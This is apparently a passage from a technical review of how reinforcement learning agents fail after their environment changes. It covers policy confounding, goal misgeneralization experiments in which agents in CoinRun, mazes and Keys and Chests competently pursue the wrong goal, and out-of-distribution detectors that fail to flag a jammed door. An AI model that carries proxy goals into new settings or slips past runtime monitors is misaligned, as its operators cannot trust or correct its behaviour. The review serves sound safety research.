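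By the main theorem, the policy confounds any π-Markov representation that uses only some of the variables of a minimal representation. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, both equalities would hold for every state that matches the kept variables, including states the agent never visits, so the representation would be Markov. But a minimal representation contains no smaller Markov representation. So if a network drops a variable because the agent's route makes it unnecessary, dropping it is safe only on that route.

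A confounded representation can also use variables that have nothing to do with the task. If the agent always starts in the same square and takes the same steps, the elapsed time determines its position, and a network could choose every action from the clock alone. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work by Song and colleagues in which agents used the game timer or background clouds as cues. In policy confounding, the agent's own behavior can produce the misleading correlation, whereas in related work on goal misgeneralization, the designers built it into the training levels. For example, when a coin always lies at the end of a level, the agent learns to run to the end and ignore the coin.

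### What happened in the three gridworlds

The 2023 experiments used Key2Door and two other small tasks. In their version of Key2Door, the agent could not observe whether it had picked up the key and had to infer this from its past locations. In Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must go to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, -1 for the wrong one, and -0.1 for each step. Once the agent has settled on one path for green and another for purple, the colour can be inferred from its position. The test adds a patch of ice that makes the agent slip from one path to the other.

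Diversion shows that the problem doesn't depend on hidden information. The observation contains the agent's column and row. The best route stays in the top row, so the network can ignore the bit for the row. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row, and that bit changes in the observation.

| Task | What the agent needs | What can replace it | Change in the test | Did random actions help? |
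|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key2Door | Whether it has the key | Its location | It starts next to the door without the key | No |
| Frozen T-Maze | The colour of the first signal | Its location | Ice moves it onto the other path | Yes |
| Diversion | Its row | Nothing, as it always stays in the top row | A sign forces it into the bottom row | Yes |

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents on the unmodified tasks, tested them on the modified ones at regular intervals and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. In all three tasks, PPO's test return at first rose along with its training return. It then fell as the agent settled on one path, while the training return stayed high. An engineer who watched only the training curve would have seen nothing wrong, and stopping earlier would have produced an agent that did better on the modified tasks.

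To see what the network used, the researchers also fed PPO's policy the same stack of observations twice in Frozen T-Maze, once with the true signal and once with the colour swapped, and measured how much the action probabilities differed. After 10,000 steps, the signal mattered most near the far end of the maze, where the agent chooses its goal. By 100,000 steps, it mattered only at the starting square. The network had learned to use the signal at the goals and later lost this ability, so it is hard to blame the failure on the network being too small or the task too difficult.

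DQN kept performing optimally in the modified tasks long after it had found the best route. PPO trains only on data from its current policy, whereas DQN also trains on older experience from its buffer, including its early exploration. This protection depends on the size of the buffer. DQN held up with a buffer of 100,000 experiences, but its test performance also fell when the buffer held only 10,000. Exploration ended after 20,000 steps, so the small buffer had lost all exploratory data by step 30,000, while the large one kept some until well past step 100,000. In a much longer training run, the large buffer would presumably lose its exploratory data too, and test performance would fall.

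More randomness can substitute for the old data. In Frozen T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer still coped with the ice if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random. PPO stopped deteriorating when a random action replaced its chosen one 20% of the time. Both measures also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

Suau's later figures suggest that occasional random actions rarely bring the agent to location 6 without the key, because getting there without it takes several wrong moves in a row and the random errors are independent. In the 2025 version of Key2Door, which has two actions, replacing 20% of actions at random leaves about 90% of them correct, and the agent has the key on 99.9% of its visits to location 6. Even an agent that moves completely at random has it on 83% of them. Starting some training episodes at location 6 without the key would be a more direct remedy, but someone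 would have to know in advance that this situation matters.

### What the advantage function changes

PPO's failure in these experiments is odd in one respect. PPO normally trains on advantages, and Suau (2025) argues that advantages should weaken policy confounding. Let $p$ be the share of one state-action pair among all the pairs that the representation lumps together, and let $\tilde Q$ be the average value of the others. The value of the whole group is then $pQ + (1-p)\tilde Q$. Subtracting it from $Q$ gives the advantage:

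$$A = (1-p)\,(Q - \tilde Q)$$

The more common a pair is, the smaller its advantage. For example, moving right at location 6 with the key always has a $Q$ value of 1, but its advantage is 0.305 for an agent that acts at random and only 0.006 for one that picks the best action 90% of the time. Without the key, the same move has a $Q$ value of 0, and its advantage is −0.695 for the first agent and −0.994 for the second. An agent that trains on raw $Q$ values gets a full push towards "right at location 6" from every common sample and no push in the other direction from the rare ones. If it trains on advantages instead, the common samples soon have almost no effect, while a rare one has a large effect.

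The two methods give the same update on average over unlimited data. They differ in practice because real training batches are small, and a batch may contain no visits to location 6 without the key. Training on $Q$ values would then strengthen the habit, while training on advantages would leave it nearly unchanged.

Suau hypothesises that PPO failed in the earlier result because of advantage normalisation. Most implementations rescale the advantages within each batch so that their average is 0 and their spread is 1. If every advantage in a batch is tiny, this step makes them large again and cancels the effect. Suau tested this with 10 seeds per condition. PPO agents trained on unnormalised advantages did well in the modified versions of all three tasks, while agents trained on $Q$ values did badly. Switching normalisation back on in Key2Door brought the failure back. Larger batches helped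 the agents with $Q$ values in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in Frozen T-Maze.

This is good evidence that a routine implementation choice matters in these tasks, but it doesn't fully establish the mechanism. In Frozen T-Maze, the agents that trained on advantages also kept using several optimal paths, so their varied data may have protected them as much as the reweighting did. The derivation also assumes that the $Q$ values come at least partly from observed returns. If a network with the same blind spot estimates them, the theorem no longer holds in this form. Suau makes no claim about larger environments and doesn't guarantee that the resulting representation is causal.

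### Not knowing which environment this is

Better training can teach a network to use the key bit, but training on single frames cannot teach it to detect a jam that leaves the frame unchanged. Whether the door is jammed is a hidden *context*, meaning a fact about the environment that affects the dynamics or rewards but does not appear in the observation. The agent sees the same square d in both contexts, "the door works" and "the door is jammed", but the best action differs.

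*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows that a similar problem arises even if the observation contains everything. An agent trains on a limited number of situations, which give it evidence $\mathcal D$. Many environments, each an MDP $\mathcal M$, are consistent with this evidence, and Bayes' rule assigns each a probability $P(\mathcal M \mid \mathcal D)$. In use, the agent faces one of these environments but cannot see which.

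This is the structure of a partially observable MDP, which they call the *epistemic POMDP* ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, not from chance in the environment). Its state is the pair $(\mathcal M, s)$, and the agent observes only $s$. At the start of each episode, $\mathcal M$ is drawn from $P(\mathcal M \mid \mathcal D)$ and then stays fixed. If the real environment comes from the assumed prior distribution, the expected return of a policy in use is exactly its return in this POMDP:

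$$J_{\mathcal M^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal M \sim P(\mathcal M \mid \mathcal D)}\left[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\right]$$

An ordinary algorithm instead looks for the best policy in the training environments, as though no others were possible. The best policy for a fully observed MDP needs no memory or randomness, but Ghosh and colleagues show how such a policy can fail in a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name its category. It keeps guessing until it is correct, up to 20 times, and loses 1 point for each wrong guess. After training on 10,000 pictures, a DQN agent either guessed a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses, like the agent that keeps pushing the jammed door.

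### What a policy without memory can and cannot do

The guessing game also shows how much memory helps. Suppose a picture has a 0.9 probability of belonging to one category and 0.1 of belonging to another. An agent that always guesses the more likely category makes 20 wrong guesses in a tenth of cases, or 2 on average. An agent with memory tries the more likely category first and then the other, so it averages 0.1 wrong guesses. Without memory, the best strategy is to guess at random, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that the ideal guessing probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the original ones, which here gives 0.75 and 0.25. This strategy averages 0.6 wrong guesses, far fewer than always repeating the same guess but six times as many as with memory.

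Their general result is similar. The best policy under this kind of uncertainty usually needs memory, and the best policy without memory is usually random. But the randomness has to match what the agent doesn't know, and adding general-purpose noise can fail badly. In the corridor, making the unusual move 1% of the time hardly ever got the agent away from the door. Raising that figure would also do harm, because a policy without memory that often turns back at a jammed door also often turns back at a working one.

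A policy can be optimal in most environments and still do badly on average. For example, an action might earn 1 point per step in 99% of the possible environments and lose 199 in the rest. Always taking it is optimal in 99% of cases, but loses 1 point per step on average. An agent that chose at random between this action and doing nothing would lose only half as much.

Suppose the door in the corridor is jammed with probability $q$. An agent without memory that always takes route A earns $0.6561(1-q)$ on average, and one that always takes route B earns 0.4305. An agent with memory can try the door once and, if it is jammed, turn back and reach the goal after 14 steps, for a return of 0.2542. At $q = 0.1$, this agent earns 0.616 on average, against 0.590 for always taking A. At $q = 0.5$, it earns 0.455, against 0.328 for always taking A. Trying the door first is better than always taking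 route B until $q$ exceeds 0.56.

The same logic applies when the reward is uncertain. Armstrong (2020), in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, imagines an agent that has learned to reach a red door, the only red object in its training maze. It now finds a blue door and a red window. Its training fits "reach a door" and "reach something red" equally well, so Armstrong suggests that it visit one and then the other. If the episode continues after the first visit, the agent has learned something about its goal, but it can act on this only if it remembers the visit.

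When applied to stale values, the argument is limited because it covers only environments to which the prior gives some probability, and it treats $\mathcal D$ as evidence about the environment the agent will meet. An agent that has opened a door a million times has excellent evidence that the door works. If it assumes that environments never change, Bayes' rule will make it confident that the door will keep working, and it will be wrong once the door jams. The prior or the training has to include the possibility of a later change.

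### How much memory helps

Experiments show that memory helps, at least with the kinds of change included in training. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control simulated machines whose controls were sometimes reversed or swapped, with no sign of this in the observation. They distinguish contexts that a single policy can handle well, such as moderate changes in mass or friction, from contexts that require incompatible actions. When a single policy could work, agents without memory scored 0.71 out of 1 and a recurrent agent called Amago scored 0.73. When the contexts were incompatible, the agents without memory fell to 0.41 and Amago stayed at 0.73. Amago also had a much larger network and a different learning algorithm, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Still, the large gap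 appeared only in the incompatible contexts, as the theory predicts. A jammed door also creates incompatible contexts, since no single route is best both with and without the jam.

Jeen and colleagues also found that memory helped in simulated walking robots. They trained on data from robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, and tested at the usual values and at double. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also makes the general point that a policy can use a history of observations to adapt to its context without being told what the context is.

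However, memory can also go out of date. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested frozen policies in Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent must repeatedly find an invisible key and then an invisible door in an 8×8 room. Their agent keeps at most the last 32 observations and a short learned summary of everything before them. It opened about 29 doors in 500 steps, while a version trained without carrying over the summary opened 2.

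They then moved the key and door every 500 steps without notice. The agent with the summary opened about 9 doors in each later layout and recovered in only about a third of those layouts. When the layout stayed the same, it opened 46 doors in the last 500 of 4,000 steps. An agent that kept its complete history opened 0.8 doors per later layout, fewer than the 1.9 opened by the agent without the summary. Old information is probably not the only reason, since the complete history had also grown longer than any in training. But a remembered key position is an estimate like any other, and it is wrong after the key moves. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of such agents, therefore treats working out when the past no longer applies as a harder problem than remembering it.

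## What have experiments with doors, keys and changed layouts shown?

In most experiments in this area, researchers train an agent, change something in its environment and measure what it does. Some agents stop acting sensibly, while others still act skilfully but head for the wrong place. Most studies record only behaviour or total reward, so they can show that a policy failed but not whether the agent's value function was also wrong.

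### Agents trained on a single layout

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) ran an early test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small environments for safety problems. In its lava world, the agent must cross a bridge over a lava lake to reach a goal. It gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The researchers trained two kinds of agent, A2C (an actor-critic method) and Rainbow (an improved version of DQN), for a million steps each, then moved the bridge up or down by one cell. In the changed world, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points per episode and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode.

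The observation listed the contents of every cell, so the agents' input showed the lava's new position. But the lava had never moved in training, so the networks did not need to learn what its position meant. Both agents' policies failed, and neither agent was competently pursuing a wrong goal. Rainbow chooses actions by their estimated value, so its estimates must also have ranked the actions wrongly, while A2C's critic might have been right or wrong.

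A2C and Rainbow were recent methods at the time, but the result is now mostly of historical interest. In 2025, Jin and colleagues used the same suite for their closed-gate test and added a change that the agent could not see because it observed only its own coordinates. In that test, the policy followed stale stored $Q$ values, but the goal was still correct.

The gate opened again at the third time step, but an agent retrained in the changed world had learned to walk around it and took 13 steps. The agent with the simple "stop" shield waited at the gate until it opened, which by chance was the best route. The researchers' own shield checks whether the agent's plan is safe over the next few steps, called the horizon. If it isn't, the shield copies the nearby $Q$ values and updates the copy with simulated moves. With a horizon of one step, the agent set off on the detour, turned back when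 the gate opened, and arrived four steps before the retrained agent.

On average over several starting squares, the retrained agent needed 35% more steps than the optimum and the agent with the one-step horizon needed 6% more. In the second gridworld, where the new obstacles stayed in place, the retrained agent found the best route and the one-step agent again needed 6% more steps. With a horizon of zero, the agent got stuck in a loop. Retraining gave the best result only when the change was permanent. The look-ahead shield did well in both worlds, but it relies on a safety model that already contains the new obstacles, and no such model exists for an unnoticed change.

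*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study on DistShift, a MiniGrid task in which the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. The policy is a decision tree that a person can read, rather than a neural network. It solved the training layout, but reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task of reaching the goal and avoiding lava. The study checked this on test levels with the goal and lava in other places. A readable policy can therefore reveal the problem before the layout changes, at least in a task this small.

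### Capable agents with the wrong goal

The lava agents lost their competence, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can also fail while staying competent. They trained PPO agents on modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test, it was at a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Another agent was trained in a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and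 went to the corner.

Keys and Chests is closer to the door-and-key task. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only chests give a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it is carrying.

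The rules and the reward were the same as before, and only the mix of objects had changed. Langosco and colleagues classify this as a failure of the agent's goal, because the agent behaved as though keys were worth collecting for their own sake. A network trained where keys were scarce would plausibly overvalue them once they were plentiful, but the experiment doesn't show this, because they did not measure the critic's estimates in this task.

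"Goal" here describes behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues give it a formal test. It compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. Either the agent was heading for some goal, or it was following an arbitrary fixed rule, such as "turn left at every wall". The probability of the path under the first explanation is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

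where $R$ runs over the possible goals and $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior probability of each. A similar sum over fixed rules gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. If the agent earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$, it counts as goal misgeneralization.

The researchers tried this on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid. A path to the goal's former location received a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, the same as a path to the true goal. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route received 0.07. The test separates the two kinds of failure well in this grid, but the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

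### The actor and the critic learned different things

The CoinRun study is unusual because the researchers also examined the value function. They collected 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, and recorded the critic's estimate for each. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference at any stage. A high estimate near the wall was accurate during training, when the coin was always there, but became stale once the coin was moved.

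Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the actor was simply following the critic to it. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an actor following the critic would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to look for the coin.

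A stale critic's estimates can therefore imply a different goal from the one the policy pursues. Inferring the agent's goal from these estimates would have led someone to predict, wrongly, that it would stop at the wall. Correcting the estimates after training would not have changed the agent's behavior, because a frozen PPO agent doesn't use them to choose actions. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch could misdirect an agent even if its critic had learned the true values.

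The evidence comes from one game and one network design, in which the actor and critic share most of their layers. The finding about the coin is also less certain than the one about the wall. Maps of which pixels affected the critic's output highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but the coin may still have had some influence.

### A replication, and a warning that the agent ignored

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a recurrent network, averaging over 10 random seeds. Their agent also ran to the end of the level, so having a memory did not prevent the failure. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests it had been collecting coins only by accident. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues had found that their agents missed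 the coin slightly less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so the coin may have had a small effect on them.

An operator could easily have missed the failure until the end of an episode. In selected videos on the *Goal Misgeneralization* project website, the agent dodges monsters and obstacles as well as before, reaches the end of the level, and stays there until time runs out, earning no reward.

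Another experiment in the paper shows that an agent may ignore a warning it receives. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and trained alongside an expert bot that always took the correct order. In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot, though its observations included the rewards it had just received, and it lost more and more points. An operator watching the rewards would have noticed at once, since doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent could still navigate, but its goal had become to follow the bot. Following the expert had always worked during training, so training did little to teach the network what a penalty for following meant.

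The agent can also cause the change itself, by succeeding at its task. In the researchers' Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then played episodes of 200 steps. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and so missed apples. Its training episodes had been too short to include this situation.

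### Which wrong goal will an agent learn?

The 2022 experiments showed that agents can learn the wrong goal, but gave no way to predict which one. In one maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggested that colour matters more than shape.

Later work suggests this was an accident of the set-up. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them on over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through one of the image's colour channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed could develop different preferences. An engineer who tests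 one trained agent may therefore be unable to predict what the next will do, even if nothing else about the training has changed.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a more regular pattern when they compared many agents. They trained 108 PPO agents in 8×8 mazes to reach objects of a given colour and shape. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession. Each agent was then tested on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The researchers scored each agent's preference for every object using the Elo method, which is used to rank chess players. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the 2022 result.

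The agents also kept some of their attraction to the first goal after a second stage of training on another one. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued the new goal's other feature less than they otherwise would have. Later training therefore doesn't simply overwrite an old goal. An agent may carry old preferences into a changed environment even if it learns to earn a high reward there.

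### Changes during training

Balloch's NovGrid, an extension of MiniGrid, changes the rules while the agent is still learning. In its DoorKeyChange task, the key that opens the door changes from yellow to blue. The agent's observations don't show the change, so it has to discover it by trying the keys. Other tasks make dangerous lava safe to walk on, or the reverse. Immediately after these changes, the agent's values are stale and its policy follows them, although the goal remains correct.

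Balloch measured how many steps an agent needed to master the new version of the task and how much reward it eventually earned. A combined score added the final reward on the old task to the total reward collected while learning the new one. One experiment compared eleven exploration methods on DoorKeyChange, with the change after 5 million steps. Reward often fell sharply and then recovered. NoisyNets, which explores by adding adjustable noise to the network's weights, did well on both speed and the combined score. A method's performance before the change did not clearly predict how well it coped with the new key.

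The speed measure makes the methods look better than they are, because it averages only runs that mastered both versions and leaves out agents that never recovered. When Balloch made the lava safe, some of the eleven methods found the new shortcut and earned more than before, while others never found it.

In a second comparison, the best design depended on the change. The agents were PPO, DreamerV2 and Balloch's own WorldCloner, which learns explicit rules for what each action does and uses them to simulate the new environment. After the key change, DreamerV2 recovered first and PPO last. When harmless lava became dangerous, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner recovered at about the same time, while PPO did not get back to the best possible performance. WorldCloner was the quickest to find the shortcut across safe lava, which DreamerV2 never found. With only three runs per agent, small differences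 in speed are not reliable evidence. Only the initial drop in performance is relevant to a frozen agent, because it can't learn to recover.

### Games that became easier

A drop in score after a change is hard to interpret if the new task is harder. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, addressed this by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, alters the memory of Atari games while they run and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. One variation stops the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. Another removes the deadly monkeys from *Kangaroo*. Some only change colours, or move the shields in *Space Invaders* by one or three pixels.

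The researchers tested agents that had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. These included DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Every type of agent scored lower overall on about 30 variations of 17 games. IMPALA held up best among the agents that learned directly from pixels, but even its score fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also had people play.

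In *Pong*, an agent can depend on a cue that seems irrelevant, the position of the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle reveals the ball's height, and earlier research had found that agents use this information. HackAtari can hold the opponent still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. This shouldn't make the game harder, but it removes the cue the agent relied on. The effect is similar to policy confounding, but the correlation came from the opponent's program rather than the agent's own habits.

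About 130 people each played one game, first in the original version and then in the changed one. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly on one, and fell clearly on *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze had a new layout. This supports the claim that most of the variations were easier. The results are less fair as a comparison between people and agents, because people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents' weights were fixed. Part of the gap may therefore be due to freezing the agents rather than to what they had learned.

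HackAtari measures scores, so it shows that policies failed but not whether the values or the goals were wrong. It does help to separate changes in appearance from changes in the rules. Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that receive a simplified picture of the objects on the screen, or a list of them, instead of the raw pixels. As expected, changes of colour had little effect on these agents, but most changes to the rules still caused large drops in score. The best of them, SCoBots, uses decision trees and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. So better perception doesn't necessarily help an agent when the rules change, for example when a door no longer opens. The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports, because each agent trained on a single game.

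### Were the agents merely overfitted?

One objection is that all these agents had simply memorised their training environment, a well-known form of overfitting. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes agents that memorised a large number of training mazes and did poorly in new ones. It introduces CoinRun, an environment that generates its levels automatically to provide a large supply of training data.

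The objection is largely right for the lava world, the closed gate and DistShift, because the agents trained on one layout and had no reason to learn anything more general. Leike and colleagues used a single layout on purpose. They argue that the test version would hardly have been a change for an agent trained on many versions of the lava world. But we can then infer little from the result about agents with more varied training.

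The objection is weaker for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels by default, and the agents could handle new ones. The agents had overfitted to the one feature that never varied, the position of the coin. It is fair to call this overfitting, but the problem remains, because real training environments also have features that never vary, such as doors that always work.

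If lack of variation is the cause, more variation should help, and several experiments tested this.

| Task | Training that led to failure | More varied training | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Coin always at the end | Coin placed at random in 2% of levels | Agents missed the coin much less often |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Coin always at the end | Coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level | Agents collected the coin wherever it was |
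| Maze with cheese, Langosco and colleagues | Cheese always in one corner | Cheese anywhere in a region around the corner | Agents improved gradually, but still relied on location until the region was quite large |
| Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues | Episodes of 25 steps | Episodes of 100 steps | Almost the same behaviour as after training on 200 steps |

The replication is the most encouraging result, because the agent had learned to look for the coin itself, even in test positions far beyond those in training. In the maze, varying the cheese's position within a small area was not enough to teach the agent to look for the cheese. The amount of variation an agent needs depends on the task, and nobody has a formula for it.

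*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account of why too little variation leaves the wrong goal in place. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still lose more than some amount $C$ of the true return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent with the wrong goal can do perfectly on all the other levels, so that it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop with this agent. But if a share $\beta$ of the levels it meets in use are distinguishing, it may lose more than $\beta C$ on average.

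For example, suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and training gets within 2% of the optimum. If 90% of the deployment levels are distinguishing and $C$ is 0.5, the agent can lose more than 0.45 of a possible reward of 1. The theorem proves only that such an agent can meet the training threshold, not that training will produce one. In CoinRun, when 2% of coins were placed at random, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 2% of its possible reward, yet this random placement was enough to change what most agents learned.

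Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by *regret*, the difference between the agent's return and the best achievable return. A second program searches for levels with high regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program creates levels with the cheese away from the corner, and the agent trains on them until it learns to find the cheese. In theory, an agent that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any mix of the available levels. In gridworld experiments, regret-based methods led agents to learn the wrong goal less often than ordinary random variation did, but they did not eliminate the problem.

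The guarantee also assumes that distinguishing levels are available in training, with correct rewards. For example, a program that can only move the cheese will never generate a level with a jammed door. Varying the coin's position also helped because the agent could see where it was, whereas the door and keys in NovGrid look the same before and after the change.

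## Can unusual observations or uncertain values raise the alarm?

A frozen agent's network still processes every observation and outputs a value or a set of action probabilities. A second program, called an out-of-distribution detector, can turn these numbers into a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The detector needs no reward signal and no change to the agent's weights, but it can detect a change in the environment only if that change affects the numbers used to compute the score.

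### How detectors compute a score

The simplest detectors measure how far an observation lies from those in training. *Mahalanobis distance* uses the training data's mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give the score of an observation $x$ as

$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

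where $\lambda I$ is a small correction for matrices that are hard to invert. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Without the correction, the point (1, 1) scores about 1.05 and the point (1, −1) scores 20, although each of its values is common on its own. Another method, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map all the training observations close to one central point. The score of a new observation is its distance from that point.

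*Random network distillation* uses two networks. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change, and the predictor $f_\theta$ learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the training observations. The score is the predictor's error:

$$z = \lVert f_\theta(o) - g(o) \rVert_2$$

The target's outputs are meaningless, but the predictor has learned to match them only for observations like those in training. A large error therefore suggests that $o$ is new.

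*Policy entropy* measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

The entropy over MiniGrid's seven actions is 1.95 if all are equally likely and 0.07 if one has probability 0.99 and the others split the rest evenly. High entropy may mean that the agent has no clear preference in an unfamiliar situation, but it can also mean that several actions are equally good.

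An *ensemble* consists of several networks that trained on the same task but differ in their random starting weights or in the samples they received. For $M$ value functions with average $\bar V(s)$, the disagreement is the standard deviation

$$\sigma(s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(V_i(s)-\bar V(s)\right)^2}$$

If five networks value a square at 0.80, 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.82, the disagreement is 0.006. If they value it at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the disagreement is 0.30.

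### When a jammed door looks like a working one

Researchers judge a detector by varying its threshold and plotting the share of real changes that trigger an alarm against the share of normal cases that do. The area under this *ROC curve*, the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

In the corridor example, the agent's observation on first reaching square d is the same whether or not the door is jammed. Any score $f(o)$ that depends only on this observation is therefore also the same, so for every threshold $c$

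$$\Pr(f(o) > c \mid \text{jammed}) = \Pr(f(o) > c \mid \text{working})$$

The rates of real and false alarms are then equal at every threshold, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This applies to all the scores above, and a larger network or more training data would not help.

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a DQN agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights and recorded 20 flights for each of nine faults, which began at step 166. They computed AUROC by comparing scores after the fault began with scores from the same steps of normal flights. When they shifted the recorded sensor readings outside their usual range, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.981 and raised the alarm immediately. When they replaced each reading with one from a few steps earlier, the best detector, which predicted each reading from the previous one and the action,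 reached only 0.697. Delayed readings are still ordinary values, so they lie close to the training data.

A fault can be detectable without altering the sensors, though. When an engine increasingly repeated one command regardless of what the agent chose, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.889 and raised the alarm after 32 steps on average, because the spacecraft drifted into positions that were rare in normal flight. A jammed door instead keeps the agent in a familiar position, on a square it visited in every training episode.

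The jam does change how long the agent stays at the door. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) separates erratic behaviour, which a monitor should catch quickly, from consistent behaviour that makes no progress, which requires watching the robot for longer. In the corridor, normal operation never produces the same observation twice in a row, so a simple counter of repeated observations would detect the jam after one bump. In a task where observations sometimes repeat harmlessly, the counter would need to wait longer to avoid false alarms.

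Adding up an ordinary novelty score over time is less reliable than counting repeats. Suppose the average score in training was 0.10 and square d scores 0.12. Ten steps normally add up to about 1.0, but to 1.2 when the agent is stuck at d. Whether this triggers an alarm depends on how much the total normally varies. If d scores 0.08 instead, the total falls to 0.8, and a detector that reacts only to high totals will never raise an alarm.

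### When the network ignores what changed

In CoinRun, the moved coin was visible, but the agents mostly ignored it. A detector that uses the raw image could in principle respond to the coin's new position. A detector that uses the policy's internal features will give the same score with and without the coin if those features don't change. Policy entropy has the same problem because the policy computes its action probabilities from those features.

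There is still a good argument for using internal features. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applies random network distillation to the features that a robot's policy computes from its observations, and argues that unusual features are a better sign of failure than unusual raw observations. A policy that has learned to ignore wallpaper will work in a room with new wallpaper, and a detector that uses the same features won't raise a false alarm there. However, this assumes that the policy ignores only things that don't matter.

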